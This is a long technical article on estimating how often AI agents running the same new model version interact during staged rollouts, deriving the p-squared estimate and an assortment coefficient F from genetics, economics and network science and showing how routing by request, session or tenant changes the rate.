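# Assortative routing and the rate at which AI agents of the same version meet

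## What a same-version encounter is and where the p-squared estimate comes from

An AI agent is a software system that observes an environment and acts on it, usually to pursue a goal a person has given it. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent as an LLM combined with software scaffolding (tools, communication protocols and a memory) that lets it carry out tasks on its own. Agents also work with other agents. In one of the paper's examples, an HR agent that processes a new hire coordinates with an IT agent that provides access and a finance agent that sets up payroll.

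The model underlying an agent changes when its developer releases a new version, though the agent's instructions and tools may stay the same. Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can still fundamentally change how a system of several agents behaves, and they call for re-testing every updated agent. The tests need to cover how two agents on the new version interact, and how much this matters during a gradual release depends on how often they meet. If the new version handles a share p of the agents' traffic, a natural first estimate is that p² of all encounters are between two agents running it. The derivation is sound, but it rests on conditions that a real deployment can easily break.

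### Vendors, operators and staged rollouts

The vendor is the company that develops a model and releases its versions. The operator is the organisation that runs a set of agents, such as a bank or a hospital. The vendor's routing system works with customer accounts, called tenants. Operators and tenants need not match one to one. A retailer with separate accounts for testing and live service is one operator and two tenants, while a software firm that runs agents for fifty clients through one account is a single tenant.

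A staged rollout, also called a canary release, gradually moves traffic to a new version if nothing goes wrong. According to the software-architecture site arc42, the new version runs beside the stable one, and a router sends it a small share of requests, often 1–5%. Automated analysis compares the two versions' error rates, latency and load over a fixed period, and then the new version's share rises in stages or all traffic goes back to the stable version. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) gives the same range for new versions of a customer-support agent, so 5% is a realistic share for the calculations below.

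A company rolling out a new version also has to decide who gets it first. *Canary Release* (2014) lists a random sample of users, the company's own employees, a single region or a single brand as possible first groups. The routing unit is what the rollout assigns a version to, such as a request, a session, a user or a tenant, and the choice of unit affects which agents meet.

The practice comes from ordinary software, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that its use for model releases has had little formal treatment where the incoming data shift over time. Agents that talk to each other add a separate difficulty, because error rates and latencies by version describe how each version handles its own requests but don't show which version was at the other end.

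### What counts as an encounter

An encounter is one exchange in which one AI agent's output becomes another's input. The two agents are its endpoints. If both endpoints run the new version, it is a same-version encounter. Encounters include direct messages and files that one agent writes and another later reads. They exclude cases where two agents compete for the same server but neither reads anything the other wrote, even though such agents can affect each other.

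In practice, a log may contain several things that could be counted, and the totals differ. Suppose the HR agent asks for an account, the IT agent replies with a question, and the HR agent answers it. Those three messages are three encounters. A system that logs calls, each made up of a request and its reply, would record fewer. Counting pairs of agents would give one, however long the exchange.

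The same-version rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by pairs or by messages. Suppose a log has 100 pairs of agents, only one of which consists of two new-version agents. That pair exchanges 40 messages, and each of the other 99 pairs exchanges one. The same-version rate is 1% by pairs, but 40 out of 139, or about 29%, by messages. Counting messages is appropriate for a fault that can occur at any message, while counting pairs is appropriate for one that depends on which two agents are working together.

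Groups need a separate calculation because a group of k agents contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and whether all k agents run the new version is a different question from whether a given pair does.

### Deriving the estimate

The physicist Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, supplies the bookkeeping. He studies networks whose points fall into types, and he arranges the links between them in a mixing matrix: each entry e(i, j) is the fraction of links that run from a point of type i to a point of type j. Here the links are encounters and the types are model versions. Adding up a row gives a(i), the share of sending ends that run version i. Adding up a column gives b(j), the share of receiving ends that run version j. When like shows no tendency to meet like, or to avoid it, every entry is the product of the two shares:

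e(i, j) = a(i) × b(j)

With only a new and an old version in play, the estimate follows in a few steps.

1. Pick an encounter at random. Its sender runs the new version with probability a(new).
2. If the receiver's version has nothing to do with the sender's, the receiver runs the new version with probability b(new), whoever the sender was. The chance that both do is therefore a(new) × b(new).
3. If the new version has the same share p at both ends, this product is p × p = p².
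4. A mixed encounter can arise in two ways, new to old or old to new, each with probability p(1 − p). Together they make 2p(1 − p).
5. The remaining encounters join two old-version agents and have probability (1 − p)². The three terms add up to 1.

At p = 5% the result is 0.25% new-new, 9.5% mixed and 90.25% old-old. In 10,000 encounters one would expect 25, 950 and 9,025. The same formulas give the rest of a rollout:

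| Share p of the new version | New-new | Mixed | Old-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.98% | 98.01% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under the same conditions, the chance that all k agents in a group run the new version is p to the power k.

One of the derivation's three assumptions is that partners are drawn independently, so the sender's version gives no information about the receiver's. This assumption fails when, for example, an operator moves all its agents to the new version at once and those agents mostly exchange work with each other. The assortment coefficient F, a correlation between the sender's and receiver's versions, measures how far a population departs from independence.

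The p-squared estimate also assumes that the new version makes up the same share of senders as of receivers. This assumption fails when the new version goes first to agents that mostly send, such as an orchestrator that hands out tasks. For example, if the new version makes up 8% of senders and 2% of receivers, its average share is still 5%, but the expected same-version rate drops from 0.25% to 0.16%.

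The derivation also assumes that p is a share of encounter endpoints, which fails when a planner uses the share of customers, requests or agents instead. For example, if 5% of agents run the new version and each has three times as many encounters as an old-version agent, the true p is about 13.6% and the correct p-squared estimate is about 1.9%. Newman makes the same distinction for networks, where a(i) and b(i) are fractions of the ends of links and can differ from the fraction of points.

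If the estimate uses the wrong share for senders or receivers, multiplying the correct shares fixes it. That doesn't work when the partners' versions depend on each other, because the shares alone no longer determine the same-version rate. With p = 5% at both ends, the rate can be anywhere from zero, if new-version agents meet only old ones, to 5%, if they meet only each other. The random-mixing estimate of 0.25% is near the bottom of that range, so it can underestimate the rate by much more than it can overestimate it.

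Simulations are often built so that independence holds. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) ran populations of agents that all used the same model and selected two agents at random at each step. Their equation for very large populations therefore contains the product of two fractions, x(i) × x(j). The types are memory states rather than versions, but the reasoning is the same as in step 2 above. Agents in a deployed fleet are not paired at random in this way.

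### Why the rate matters

Canary releases work well for faults that can appear in a single copy. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a defective version that fails 20% of its requests. If that version receives 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail, and the damage is proportional to the traffic exposed.

Suppose instead that the fault appears only when two copies of the new version meet, and again in 20% of those cases. Under random mixing at p = 5%, it shows up in 0.05% of encounters, or one in 2,000. It would also be hard to notice among the new version's own encounters, because mixed ones outnumber new-new ones by 38 to 1. Going from 5% to full release multiplies the rate of the single-copy fault by 20 and the rate of the two-copy fault by 400. A week at 5% with no faults seen is therefore decent evidence against a single-copy fault, but much weaker evidence against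 a two-copy fault.

Same-version encounters matter only if groups of copies do things that single copies don't. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested groups of agents that each ran a single model. Sixteen agents had one job each and could send it to either of two simulated servers before a deadline. One server had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In the controlled version of the test, code scripted the opening rounds so that nine agents remained for the final decision. The recovered server could take six jobs and the other server could take two, so eight of the nine jobs could still finish. Every agent received the same prompt, which included a record of a successful request to the recovered server, and none could see the others' choices.

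The researchers ran 24 groups of nine agents for each of five models. Groups on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna completed 6.04 jobs on average. Groups on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 6.00, because all or nearly all their agents went to the recovered server and left the other idle. Agents on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose the smaller server, and their groups completed 4.88. Groups would average 7.40 if each agent chose independently with the best fixed probability. Agents on the four models that crowded the recovered server each made a sensible choice based on correct evidence, but their groups completed fewer jobs because so many agents made the same choice.

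A follow-up test bears even more directly on monitoring. Ezaki and colleagues added a number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine members of a group got the same number, and in the other each member got a different one, with every number appearing equally often overall. Groups on Sol completed 5.12 jobs with a common number and 7.25 with distinct ones. Yet the total of requests to the recovered server hardly moved: 160 of 216 in the first condition, 158 in the second. A dashboard of choices per version would have looked nearly the same in both. (Haiku's agents ignored the numbers and all kept choosing the recovered server.)

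The experiment is limited evidence about encounters. The agents sent each other no messages and interacted only through the servers' capacity, so by the definition above the final round contained no encounters. Every group ran one model, so the experiment doesn't show how a group of old and new versions would have done. The follow-up also shows that identical prompts were part of the cause, at least for Sol and Gemini. The experiment is still a clear case of a loss that depends on how copies' choices combine. Under random mixing at p = 5%, a group of nine would consist entirely of new-version agents about twice in a trillion draws, so if such groups turn up during a rollout, something other than chance has put the copies together.

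Conversations between copies are closer to encounters in the strict sense. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Two copies of one model drifted towards an end state characteristic of that model. In mixed pairs, the partners drew each other away from those end states, but not equally. Claude Haiku had a strong influence on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Mixed encounters are therefore a poor guide to how same-version encounters develop.

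Those pairs differed in model, but a rollout usually replaces one version with the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, suggests that versions can differ too. Its figures are approximate because they were read from charts. Of 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, about 32% ended in capitalised affirmations and celebratory emoji. That ending disappeared from version 4.5 onwards, and about 57% of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 dwindled to single emoji.

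Some group effects can occur even when the agents aren't copies of each other. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents' scores converged over successive rounds and became harder to shift, both in groups running a single model and in 16 mixed-model set-ups. A 5% rollout is more likely to reveal this kind of effect than one that requires copies, because the effect can also appear in the 9.5% of encounters that are mixed.

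## A coefficient for the departure from random mixing

The assortment coefficient F extends the random-mixing estimate to fleets whose agents aren't paired independently. If the new version makes up the same share p of senders and of receivers, the same-version rate is

P(new, new) = p² + F × p(1 − p)

When F = 0, the second term is zero and the rate is p². When F = 1, the rate is p, because new-version agents meet only each other. As an illustration, if F = 0.2 and p = 5%, the rate is 0.25% + 0.2 × 4.75% = 1.2%, almost five times the random-mixing estimate.

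### Deriving the formula

F is a correlation, and the formula follows from the definition of one.

1. Give each endpoint a number: 1 if it runs the new version, 0 if it runs the old one. Call the sender's number X and the receiver's Y.
2. X and Y both have mean p and variance p(1 − p).
3. The product XY equals 1 only when both endpoints run the new version, so its mean is P(new, new).
4. The covariance of X and Y is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, or P(new, new) − p².
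5. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, whose product here is p(1 − p). So F = [P(new, new) − p²] / [p(1 − p)], and rearranging gives the formula above.

The rates of the other encounters follow because the shares must still add up. Mixed encounters make up 2p(1 − p)(1 − F) of the total, and old-old encounters make up (1 − p)² + F × p(1 − p). In the example with p = 5% and F = 0.2, these come to 7.6% and 91.2%. Random mixing would give 9.5% mixed encounters, so F is also the fraction by which mixed encounters fall below the random-mixing rate.

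For someone looking for faults in the new version, the more useful number may be how often one new copy meets another. Dividing the same-version rate by p gives

P(partner new | self new) = p + F(1 − p)

For an old copy, the chance of a new partner is p(1 − F). In the example, 24% of a new copy's partners are new, instead of 5% under random mixing, and 96% of an old copy's partners are old, instead of 95%. Anyone who checked for assortment by looking at the old version's partners would probably miss it.

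### How far F can fall below zero

A correlation can in general run from −1 to +1, but F can reach −1 only when p is one half. The same-version rate can't be negative, so p² + F × p(1 − p) must be at least zero. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives

F ≥ −p/(1 − p)

The limit is about −0.01 at p = 1%, −0.053 at 5%, −0.25 at 20% and −1 at 50%. At a 5% share, new-version agents already meet each other so rarely under random mixing that they can't meet much less often. If they never met, new-new encounters would drop from 0.25% to zero and mixed encounters would rise from 9.5% to 10%. When p is above one half, old-old encounters reach zero first and the limit becomes −(1 − p)/p.

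Newman gives a different minimum for his network coefficient, but it assumes that every link joins unlike types. With two versions, that can happen only at p = 50%. At p = 5%, there are too many old-version endpoints for all of them to be paired with new-version ones, and his expression would give −9.5, although a correlation cannot be below −1.

The economics paper *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) studies which preferences evolution favours when people don't meet at random. It defines an index of assortativity as the value the coefficient approaches as one type becomes vanishingly rare, and shows that this index lies between 0 and 1. The index can't be negative because the coefficient's lower limit, −p/(1 − p), approaches zero as p does.

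They note an exception for small populations, which also matters for small fleets. Suppose N agents pair up at random and K of them run the new version. A new copy can't meet itself, so it has K − 1 possible partners running the new version among the other N − 1 agents, while an old copy has K. This difference makes F equal to −1/(N − 1), which is −0.05 in a fleet of 21 agents and negligible in a fleet of thousands.

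### The effect at small shares

The table gives the same-version rate for three shares and three values of F, with each rate as a multiple of p² in brackets. The values of F are illustrative, not measured.

| Share p of the new version | F = 0 | F = 0.2 | F = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.208% (20.8 times) | 0.604% (60.4 times) |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% (4.8 times) | 3.1% (12.4 times) |
| 20% | 4% | 7.2% (1.8 times) | 13.6% (3.4 times) |

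Dividing the central formula by p² shows why the multiples shrink down each column. The true rate is 1 + F(1 − p)/p times the random-mixing estimate, and (1 − p)/p falls from 99 at a 1% share to 4 at 20%. At the start of a rollout, when p is 1%, an F of 0.01 nearly doubles the rate, although many analysts would dismiss a correlation of that size as noise.

When p is small and F isn't, the rate is close to F × p, so it grows roughly in proportion to the share instead of its square. Between a 5% stage and full release, the rate of a fault that needs two copies rises 400-fold under random mixing, 83-fold with F = 0.2, and 32-fold with F = 0.6. A week without such faults at 5% is therefore better evidence about them than it would be under random mixing, provided that the encounters at 5% resemble those at full release.

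Alger and Weibull imagine business students who set up firms in pairs after graduating. Each class has 100 students, half of all partnerships are between classmates, and new teaching on ethics changes the views of 40 students in one class. If there are very many schools, a student with the new views finds a like-minded partner with probability 39/99 × 1/2, so the index is about 0.2. The same arithmetic would apply to an operator that upgraded 40 of its 100 agents, if half of their encounters were with other agents in the fleet and almost no agents outside it had the new version.

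Newman calculated a coefficient of 0.621 for sexual partnerships by race in a 1992 San Francisco study, and 0.586 for American college football games by conference. The football figure results from the schedule, which mostly pairs teams from the same conference.

### Wright's coefficient in genetics

The geneticist Sewall Wright, who was interested in inbreeding in cattle, developed F in the 1920s to describe populations that depart from random mating. An animal inherits one copy of a gene from each parent. If one variant makes up a share p of all copies, random mating gives p² of animals two copies of it. When relatives mate, their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same variant. An animal corresponds to an encounter in a fleet, its two gene copies to the endpoints, and the variants to model versions.

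Of the 1,612 scarlet tiger moths in E. B. Ford's counts, 1,469 had two copies of the common variant, 138 had one of each and 5 had two copies of the rare one. The rare variant therefore made up 4.6% of gene copies, close to a new version's share in a 5% rollout. Random mating would give about 141.2 moths with one of each and 3.4 with two rare copies, so F = 1 − 138/141.2, or about 0.023. Although F is small, there were 47% more moths with two rare copies than expected, but this excess is fewer than two moths and could easily be chance.

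A positive F can also be read as a probability. Suppose that in a fraction F of encounters both agents are certain to run the same version, perhaps because their operator upgrades them together. In all other encounters, the receiver's version is independent of the sender's. A new-version sender then has a new-version partner with probability F + (1 − F)p, which equals p + F(1 − p). Geneticists similarly read F as the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene descend from the same ancestral copy.

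Wright (1965), in *The Interpretation of Population Structure by F-Statistics*, considered this reading a useful supplement but thought correlations gave a broader basis for comparing populations. One of his reasons was that correlations can be negative and probabilities can't. The same reason applies to fleets, where some arrangements keep copies apart. (Genetics also has a form of F for populations split into groups, based on how much the variant's share varies between them.)

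Mating can depart from random through inbreeding, in which mates are related, or through what geneticists call assortative mating, in which they resemble each other in a trait. *The Effect of Assortative Mating on the Genetic Composition of a Population* (Crow and Felsenstein, 1968) traces the theory to papers by R. A. Fisher in 1918 and Wright in 1921.

### Bergstrom's index of assortativity

In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2001), the economist Ted Bergstrom uses a similar measure to explain how cooperation can survive. He considers individuals who always cooperate or always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Types with higher payoffs multiply faster. Cooperators lose out if partners meet at random, but they can do better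 than defectors if they meet each other often enough.

His index of assortativity is the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector does. For model versions, it is the chance that a new copy meets a new copy minus the chance that an old copy does. The two conditional probabilities derived earlier give

[p + F(1 − p)] − p(1 − F) = F

so Bergstrom's index and the correlation are the same number. One can also start from the index and recover the formula. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, points out that for every player of one type who meets the other type, there is a player of the other type who meets the first. If s is a new copy's chance of a new partner and t is an old copy's, this means that p(1 − s) = (1 − p)t. Writing F for s − t and solving gives t = p(1 − F) and s = p + F(1 − p).

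Skyrms also shows that the same difference is the R in Hamilton's rule, a condition from biology for the spread of altruism. In his version of the model, cooperation spreads when R times the benefit of receiving help exceeds the cost of giving it. In *Models of Assortative Matching* (2012), Bergstrom describes one of his two models as corresponding closely to Wright's F-statistic from genetics, "also known as the coefficient of inbreeding, or index of assortativity".

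The index may change as one type becomes more common. For siblings, Alger and Weibull give a value of one half whatever the type's share. But Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, examines a model of Bergstrom's in which players choose partners by imperfect labels. Apparent cooperators pair with each other, so apparent defectors have only each other to pair with. If three-quarters of cooperators and three-fifths of defectors carry the correct label, the index is about 0.02 when cooperators make up 5% of the population and 0.13 when they make up half. Agents rarely choose partners this way, but the example shows why it is risky to reuse a value of F from one rollout stage at the next. Each column of the table above holds F constant, although it may vary in a real fleet.

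### Newman's coefficient and more than two versions

Newman's coefficient r starts from the whole mixing matrix. It compares the share of links that join like types with the share expected under random mixing, and divides the excess by the largest excess possible:

r = [Σ e(i, i) − Σ a(i)b(i)] / [1 − Σ a(i)b(i)]

When there are two versions and each has the same share at both ends of an encounter, random mixing makes 2p(1 − p) of encounters mixed, which is the denominator of Newman's ratio. The actual share of mixed encounters is 2p(1 − p)(1 − F), so the numerator is F × 2p(1 − p) and r = F. Wright's correlation, Bergstrom's difference and Newman's ratio therefore agree in this case.

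Newman's formula works for any number of versions, which is useful when a vendor still has several old ones in service, and r is easy to compute with standard network software. *Interior–Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) restates r as modularity, a common score for how strongly links stay within groups, divided by 1 − Σ a(i)b(i). The paper's claim that r is equivalent to an ordinary correlation for any set of categories is too broad. With three versions numbered 1, 2 and 3, the correlation depends on which version gets which number, but r doesn't.

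A single r for several versions can hide the fact that a small version meets only itself, which a rollout planner would want to know. Newman gives the example of a network with 100 points of one type, 100 of another and 2 of a third. The two large types mix at random with each other, and the two points of the small type link only to each other. His coefficient for this network is 0.029. He considers the low value a strength because 99% of the network mixes at random, and he contrasts it with an older measure that gives 0.50.

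If the small type were a new model version, however, its share would be about 1% and its copies would meet only each other, so its same-version rate would be about a hundred times p². With equal shares at both ends, r is an average of each version's F against all the others, weighted by a(1 − a), where a is the version's share, so a version with a small share contributes little to r. Calculating F separately for the new version, with all the others grouped into one class called "old", avoids this problem and gives F = 1 here.

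### Unequal shares among senders and receivers

The three measures separate when the new version makes up different shares of senders and receivers. Call the shares p₁ and p₂. The derivation of the correlation still works, but the means and standard deviations now differ:

P(new, new) = p₁p₂ + F × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The second term is the covariance between the sender's and receiver's versions. In the earlier example, a new version makes up 8% of senders and 2% of receivers, so if pairing were independent, 0.16% of encounters would be between two agents of that version. If the share were instead 0.8%, an illustrative figure, the covariance would be 0.64 percentage points, the correlation F about 0.17, and Newman's r about 0.13.

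Bergstrom's difference depends on whether it is calculated for senders or for receivers. A new-version sender reaches a new-version receiver 10% of the time and an old-version sender does so 1.3% of the time, a difference of about 0.09. A new-version receiver is reached by a new-version sender 40% of the time and an old-version receiver 7.3% of the time, a difference of about 0.33. These figures are all correct, but putting any one of them into the equal-shares formula with p = 5% would give the wrong rate. It is safer to report the new version's share of senders and its share of receivers, together with either the covariance or the same-version rate.

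Unequal shares also lower the maximum value of F. The rate can't exceed the smaller of the two shares, which is 2% in this example, so F would be about 0.48 even if every new-version receiver heard only from new-version senders.

### What the coefficient leaves out

F is an average over a fleet's encounters, so it doesn't show which agents met. With p = 5% and F = 0.2, the expected number of same-version encounters is 120 in every 10,000. These could involve 120 pairs of agents, each at a different company, or a single pair that met 120 times in one payroll system. A fault that depends on a particular pair's tools or instructions would have 120 chances to appear in the first case and, in effect, one in the second.

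F also does not depend on the volume of traffic. Two fleets with 10 million and 10,000 encounters a day can have the same p and the same F, but the larger has 120,000 same-version encounters a day and the smaller has 120. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 same-version encounters would probably appear within a day in the larger fleet, but would take more than a year on average in the smaller one.

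Larger groups are harder still to describe, because F covers only pairs. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, calls group formation non-assortative only if cooperators and defectors are equally likely to end up in a group of any given size with any given number of cooperators among the other members. This condition involves a separate probability for each combination of size and number, and one coefficient can't replace them all.

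Groups can form non-randomly even when F = 0. Suppose p is 50% and a scheduler builds groups of three. A quarter of the groups have no new-version agents, and the rest have two, in random positions. Any two positions then both have the new version a quarter of the time, as under random mixing. But no group consists of three new-version agents, whereas independent draws would produce such a group 12.5% of the time.

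When F is positive, the error can go the other way and be enormous. Suppose p is 5% and agents meet in groups of nine. In a fifth of the groups, all members run the same version, which has a 5% chance of being the new one, and the other groups form at random. Then F for pairs is 0.2, and about 1 group in 100 consists entirely of agents running the new version, compared with two in a trillion under random mixing. If the new version's share instead follows a beta distribution across groups, with the same mean and F, the figure is about 1 in 6,000.

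## How routing rules and customers' version settings sort agents by version

A router that splits traffic between two versions of a model can pick a version at random for each request or once for each customer account. At p = 5%, this choice alone can change the same-version rate by a factor of up to 20. Customers' settings sort agents further, because many customers decide when or whether their agents move to a new version.

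### How a router assigns a version

Vendors publish little about their own routers. Anthropic said in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it doesn't typically share much technical detail about its infrastructure. Companies that sell rollout software describe their methods more fully, and an operator can use this software to choose which model version its agents call.

LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* explains one common method. The software runs an identifier, such as a user's or an organisation's key, through a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The number places the identifier in one of 100,000 buckets. If the new version comes first in the list and has a 5% share, buckets 1 to 5,000 get it. Raising the share to 25% adds buckets 5,001 to 25,000, so everyone who already had the new version keeps it.

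The hash also includes the name of the rollout rule, which LaunchDarkly calls a flag. Suppose an operator controls its planning agents with one flag and its worker agents with another, and each flag assigns the new version to 5% of routing units. The two assignments are independent, so even within a single account, both agents run the new version in only 0.25% of encounters between planners and workers. If one flag controls both kinds of agent and the account is the routing unit, the figure is 5%. For customers who want two flags to reach the same people, LaunchDarkly recommends defining a fixed group and targeting it with both flags.

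An operator that reuses a feature flag for the next model release will upgrade the same accounts first, because their buckets haven't changed. If a fault occurs only when two of the accounts upgraded later both have copies of the new version, it won't appear until a later stage of each rollout.

Some calls arrive without the identifier that the rule needs. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* warns that each such call gets a randomly drawn version, so the same user can switch versions between calls. When a LaunchDarkly rule splits traffic by user and a call carries only another kind of identifier, such as a device, the software serves the first version on the list that has a share above zero. If that is the new version, all such calls get it, even if its nominal share is 5%. LaunchDarkly describes this situation as rare, but agents that run in the background for no particular user could easily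 cause it.

### F for each routing unit

The two endpoints of an encounter get the same version if the router uses the same identifier for both, and their versions are close to independent if it uses different identifiers. F therefore equals w, the share of encounters in which the endpoints have the same identifier.

| Routing unit | Encounters in which both endpoints get the same draw | F |
|---|---|---|
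| Request | None | About 0 |
| Session | Those inside one session | The share of encounters inside a session |
| User | Those between agents that act for one user | The share of encounters inside a user's set of agents |
| Tenant | Those inside one customer account | The share of encounters inside a tenant |

Splitting by request comes closest to random mixing, but it lets an agent change version mid-conversation. At p = 5%, an agent that calls the model 20 times has a 64% chance of using both versions. These changes affect which faults can appear. Suppose two agents take turns for 20 messages. If the router draws a version for each message, about 4.4% of conversations include at least one new-new encounter, but almost none are new-new throughout. If each agent instead keeps one independently drawn version, 0.25% of conversations are new-new throughout. The rate per encounter is 0.25% in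 both cases. The drift that Ko and Geiping observed between copies of a model built up over many turns, so it would have almost no chance to develop in a rollout split by request.

Rollout advice tends to favour assigning versions to units larger than a single request. GrowthBook's *Canary releases for AI models* recommends that a user who gets the new version on the first request keep getting it on later ones, because measurements of output quality would otherwise mix the two versions. That is good advice for judging a single agent, but p² is reliable only when each request is assigned separately.

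Anthropic's postmortem describes such routing in a large AI service. In August 2025, a bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. In the worst hour, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Over the whole incident, which is a different period, about 30% of active users of the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The incident was not a rollout of a new model, but follow-up requests were clearly not assigned to servers independently of earlier ones.

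If a session is one agent's conversation with the model, two agents that exchange work have separate sessions and F is near zero. If a session covers a whole task that several agents work on, those agents all have the same version.

If versions are split by tenant, p is 5%, and 60% of encounters happen inside a tenant, then F is 0.6 and the same-version rate is 3.1%, or 12.4 times p². The unit can also be larger than a tenant. In one of LaunchDarkly's examples, the software hashes the user's country, so everyone in the same country gets the same version. In that case, w is the share of encounters inside a country.

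The rule that F is about w assumes that the upgraded tenants are typical. Suppose w averages 0.6 across the fleet, but the tenants on the new version keep 90% of their encounters internal. At p = 5%, the rate is about 4.5% and F is about 0.9. A planner who knows which tenants will upgrade first should therefore use the average w for those tenants instead of the fleet's average.

### The Wahlund effect

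Tenants often run both versions at once, for instance when one team upgrades its agents before another. The calculation above doesn't cover this case, but a more general rule does.

1. Let p(i) be the new version's share of the endpoints in tenant i's internal encounters. If the tenant's agents pair up at random, p(i)² of those encounters are new-new.
2. Let c(i) be tenant i's share of all the internal encounters in the fleet. The same-version rate inside tenants is then the sum of c(i) × p(i)².
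3. The average share, p, is the sum of c(i) × p(i). The variance of the shares is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or Σ c(i)p(i)² − p².
4. Rearranging gives the rate inside tenants: p² + the variance of the tenants' shares.

The variance can't be negative, so when each tenant mixes at random, the rate inside tenants is at least p², and it equals p² only if all tenants have the same share. Geneticists call this the Wahlund effect, after Sten Wahlund, who described it in 1928. If several populations each mate at random but a gene variant is more common in some than in others, the combined population has fewer animals with one copy of each variant than a single randomly mating population would. In a fleet, mixed encounters inside tenants fall by twice the variance, while new-new and old-old encounters each rise by the variance.

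The table shows four ways of spreading the same 5% average over tenants of equal size. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) gives F for encounters inside tenants.

| Tenants' shares of the new version | Variance | New-new rate inside tenants | F inside tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 5% | 0 | 0.25% | 0 |
| Half at 10%, half at 0% | 0.0025 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| One in 10 at 50%, the rest at 0% | 0.0225 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
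| One in 20 at 100%, the rest at 0% | 0.0475 | 5% | 1 |

The value for the whole fleet is the last column multiplied by w, as long as encounters between tenants are close to random. With w = 0.6, the third row gives F = 0.28 and a same-version rate of 1.6%.

The effect is easy to miss because each tenant looks normal on its own. In the third row, a quarter of each upgraded tenant's internal encounters are new-new, as random mixing predicts at a share of 50%. The excess appears only when an analyst combines the tenants and compares the total with the square of the average share.

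Ordinary targeting rules create this kind of variation. One of Cloudflare's examples turns a feature on for every enterprise customer and for 25% of all other users. Suppose the feature is a new model version, enterprise agents account for 20% of endpoints, and agents meet only others on the same kind of plan. The new version's overall share is 40%, so p² is 16%. The variance of the two groups' shares adds 0.09, which makes the true rate 25%.

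The groups can also be cloud platforms. In Anthropic's routing incident, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, far below the 16% in the worst hour. The fix reached all of Vertex AI and Anthropic's own platform by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September. If a new model version spread as unevenly, an estimate based on its average share across platforms would miss most of the same-version encounters within each one.

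The correction for small fleets also applies to tenants with few agents. If 5 of a tenant's 10 agents run the new version, both agents run it in 5/10 × 4/9 = 22% of random pairs, instead of 25%.

### Encounters between tenants

Assignment by tenant has the opposite effect on encounters between tenants. Suppose exactly one of 20 equal-sized tenants has the new version. The share p is 5%, but no encounter between different tenants can be new-new. If each tenant meets all the others equally often, 10% of these encounters are mixed and 90% are old-old. F between tenants is then −1/19, or about −0.053, the lowest value possible at this share.

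If K of N equal tenants have the new version, the new-new rate between tenants is K(K − 1)/[N(N − 1)] and F is −1/(N − 1), as for single agents in a small fleet. The rate is below the square of the new version's share, but the gap shrinks quickly as the number of tenants grows. At a 5% share, whose square is 0.25%, the rate is 0.13% with 40 tenants, 0.20% with 100 and 0.245% with 1,000.

Combining the encounters inside and between tenants gives

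F = w − (1 − w)/(N − 1)

With 20 tenants and w = 0.6, F is 0.58 and the same-version rate is 3.0%, slightly below the earlier 3.1%. If agents chose partners without regard to tenant, one encounter in 20 would be inside a tenant. F would then be zero, because the excess inside tenants would cancel the deficit between tenants.

The deficit hardly changes the total, but it matters a great deal for faults that occur only between two organisations, such as those in a negotiation between a buyer's agent and a seller's. A first stage with one upgraded tenant can run for months without two new-version agents from different organisations meeting. The same is true when a vendor starts with its own staff. *Canary Release* mentions that Facebook's first canary was visible only to the company's employees.

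Hashing adds an element of chance when there are few tenants. A router that gives each of 20 tenants a 5% chance of the new version will upgrade none of them 36% of the time, exactly one 38% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. Future AGI's *Agent Rollout Strategies in 2026*, a post by a company that sells routing software, warns that a random 5% split can put all of a large tenant's traffic on the new version. This is a real risk when the tenant is the routing unit, though hardly one when a busy tenant's requests each get their own draw. The company recommends stratifying the sample by type of tenant. Stratification makes the new version's share of each type more predictable, but F inside tenants is still 1 if whole tenants switch. (A planner can also assign versions deliberately, by clusters of agents that work together.)

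### Canary tags that follow a request

The table of routing units gives F as about zero for splits by request, assuming the system draws a version at random for every call to the model. Some systems draw only once, when a request enters, and use that version for all the work that follows.

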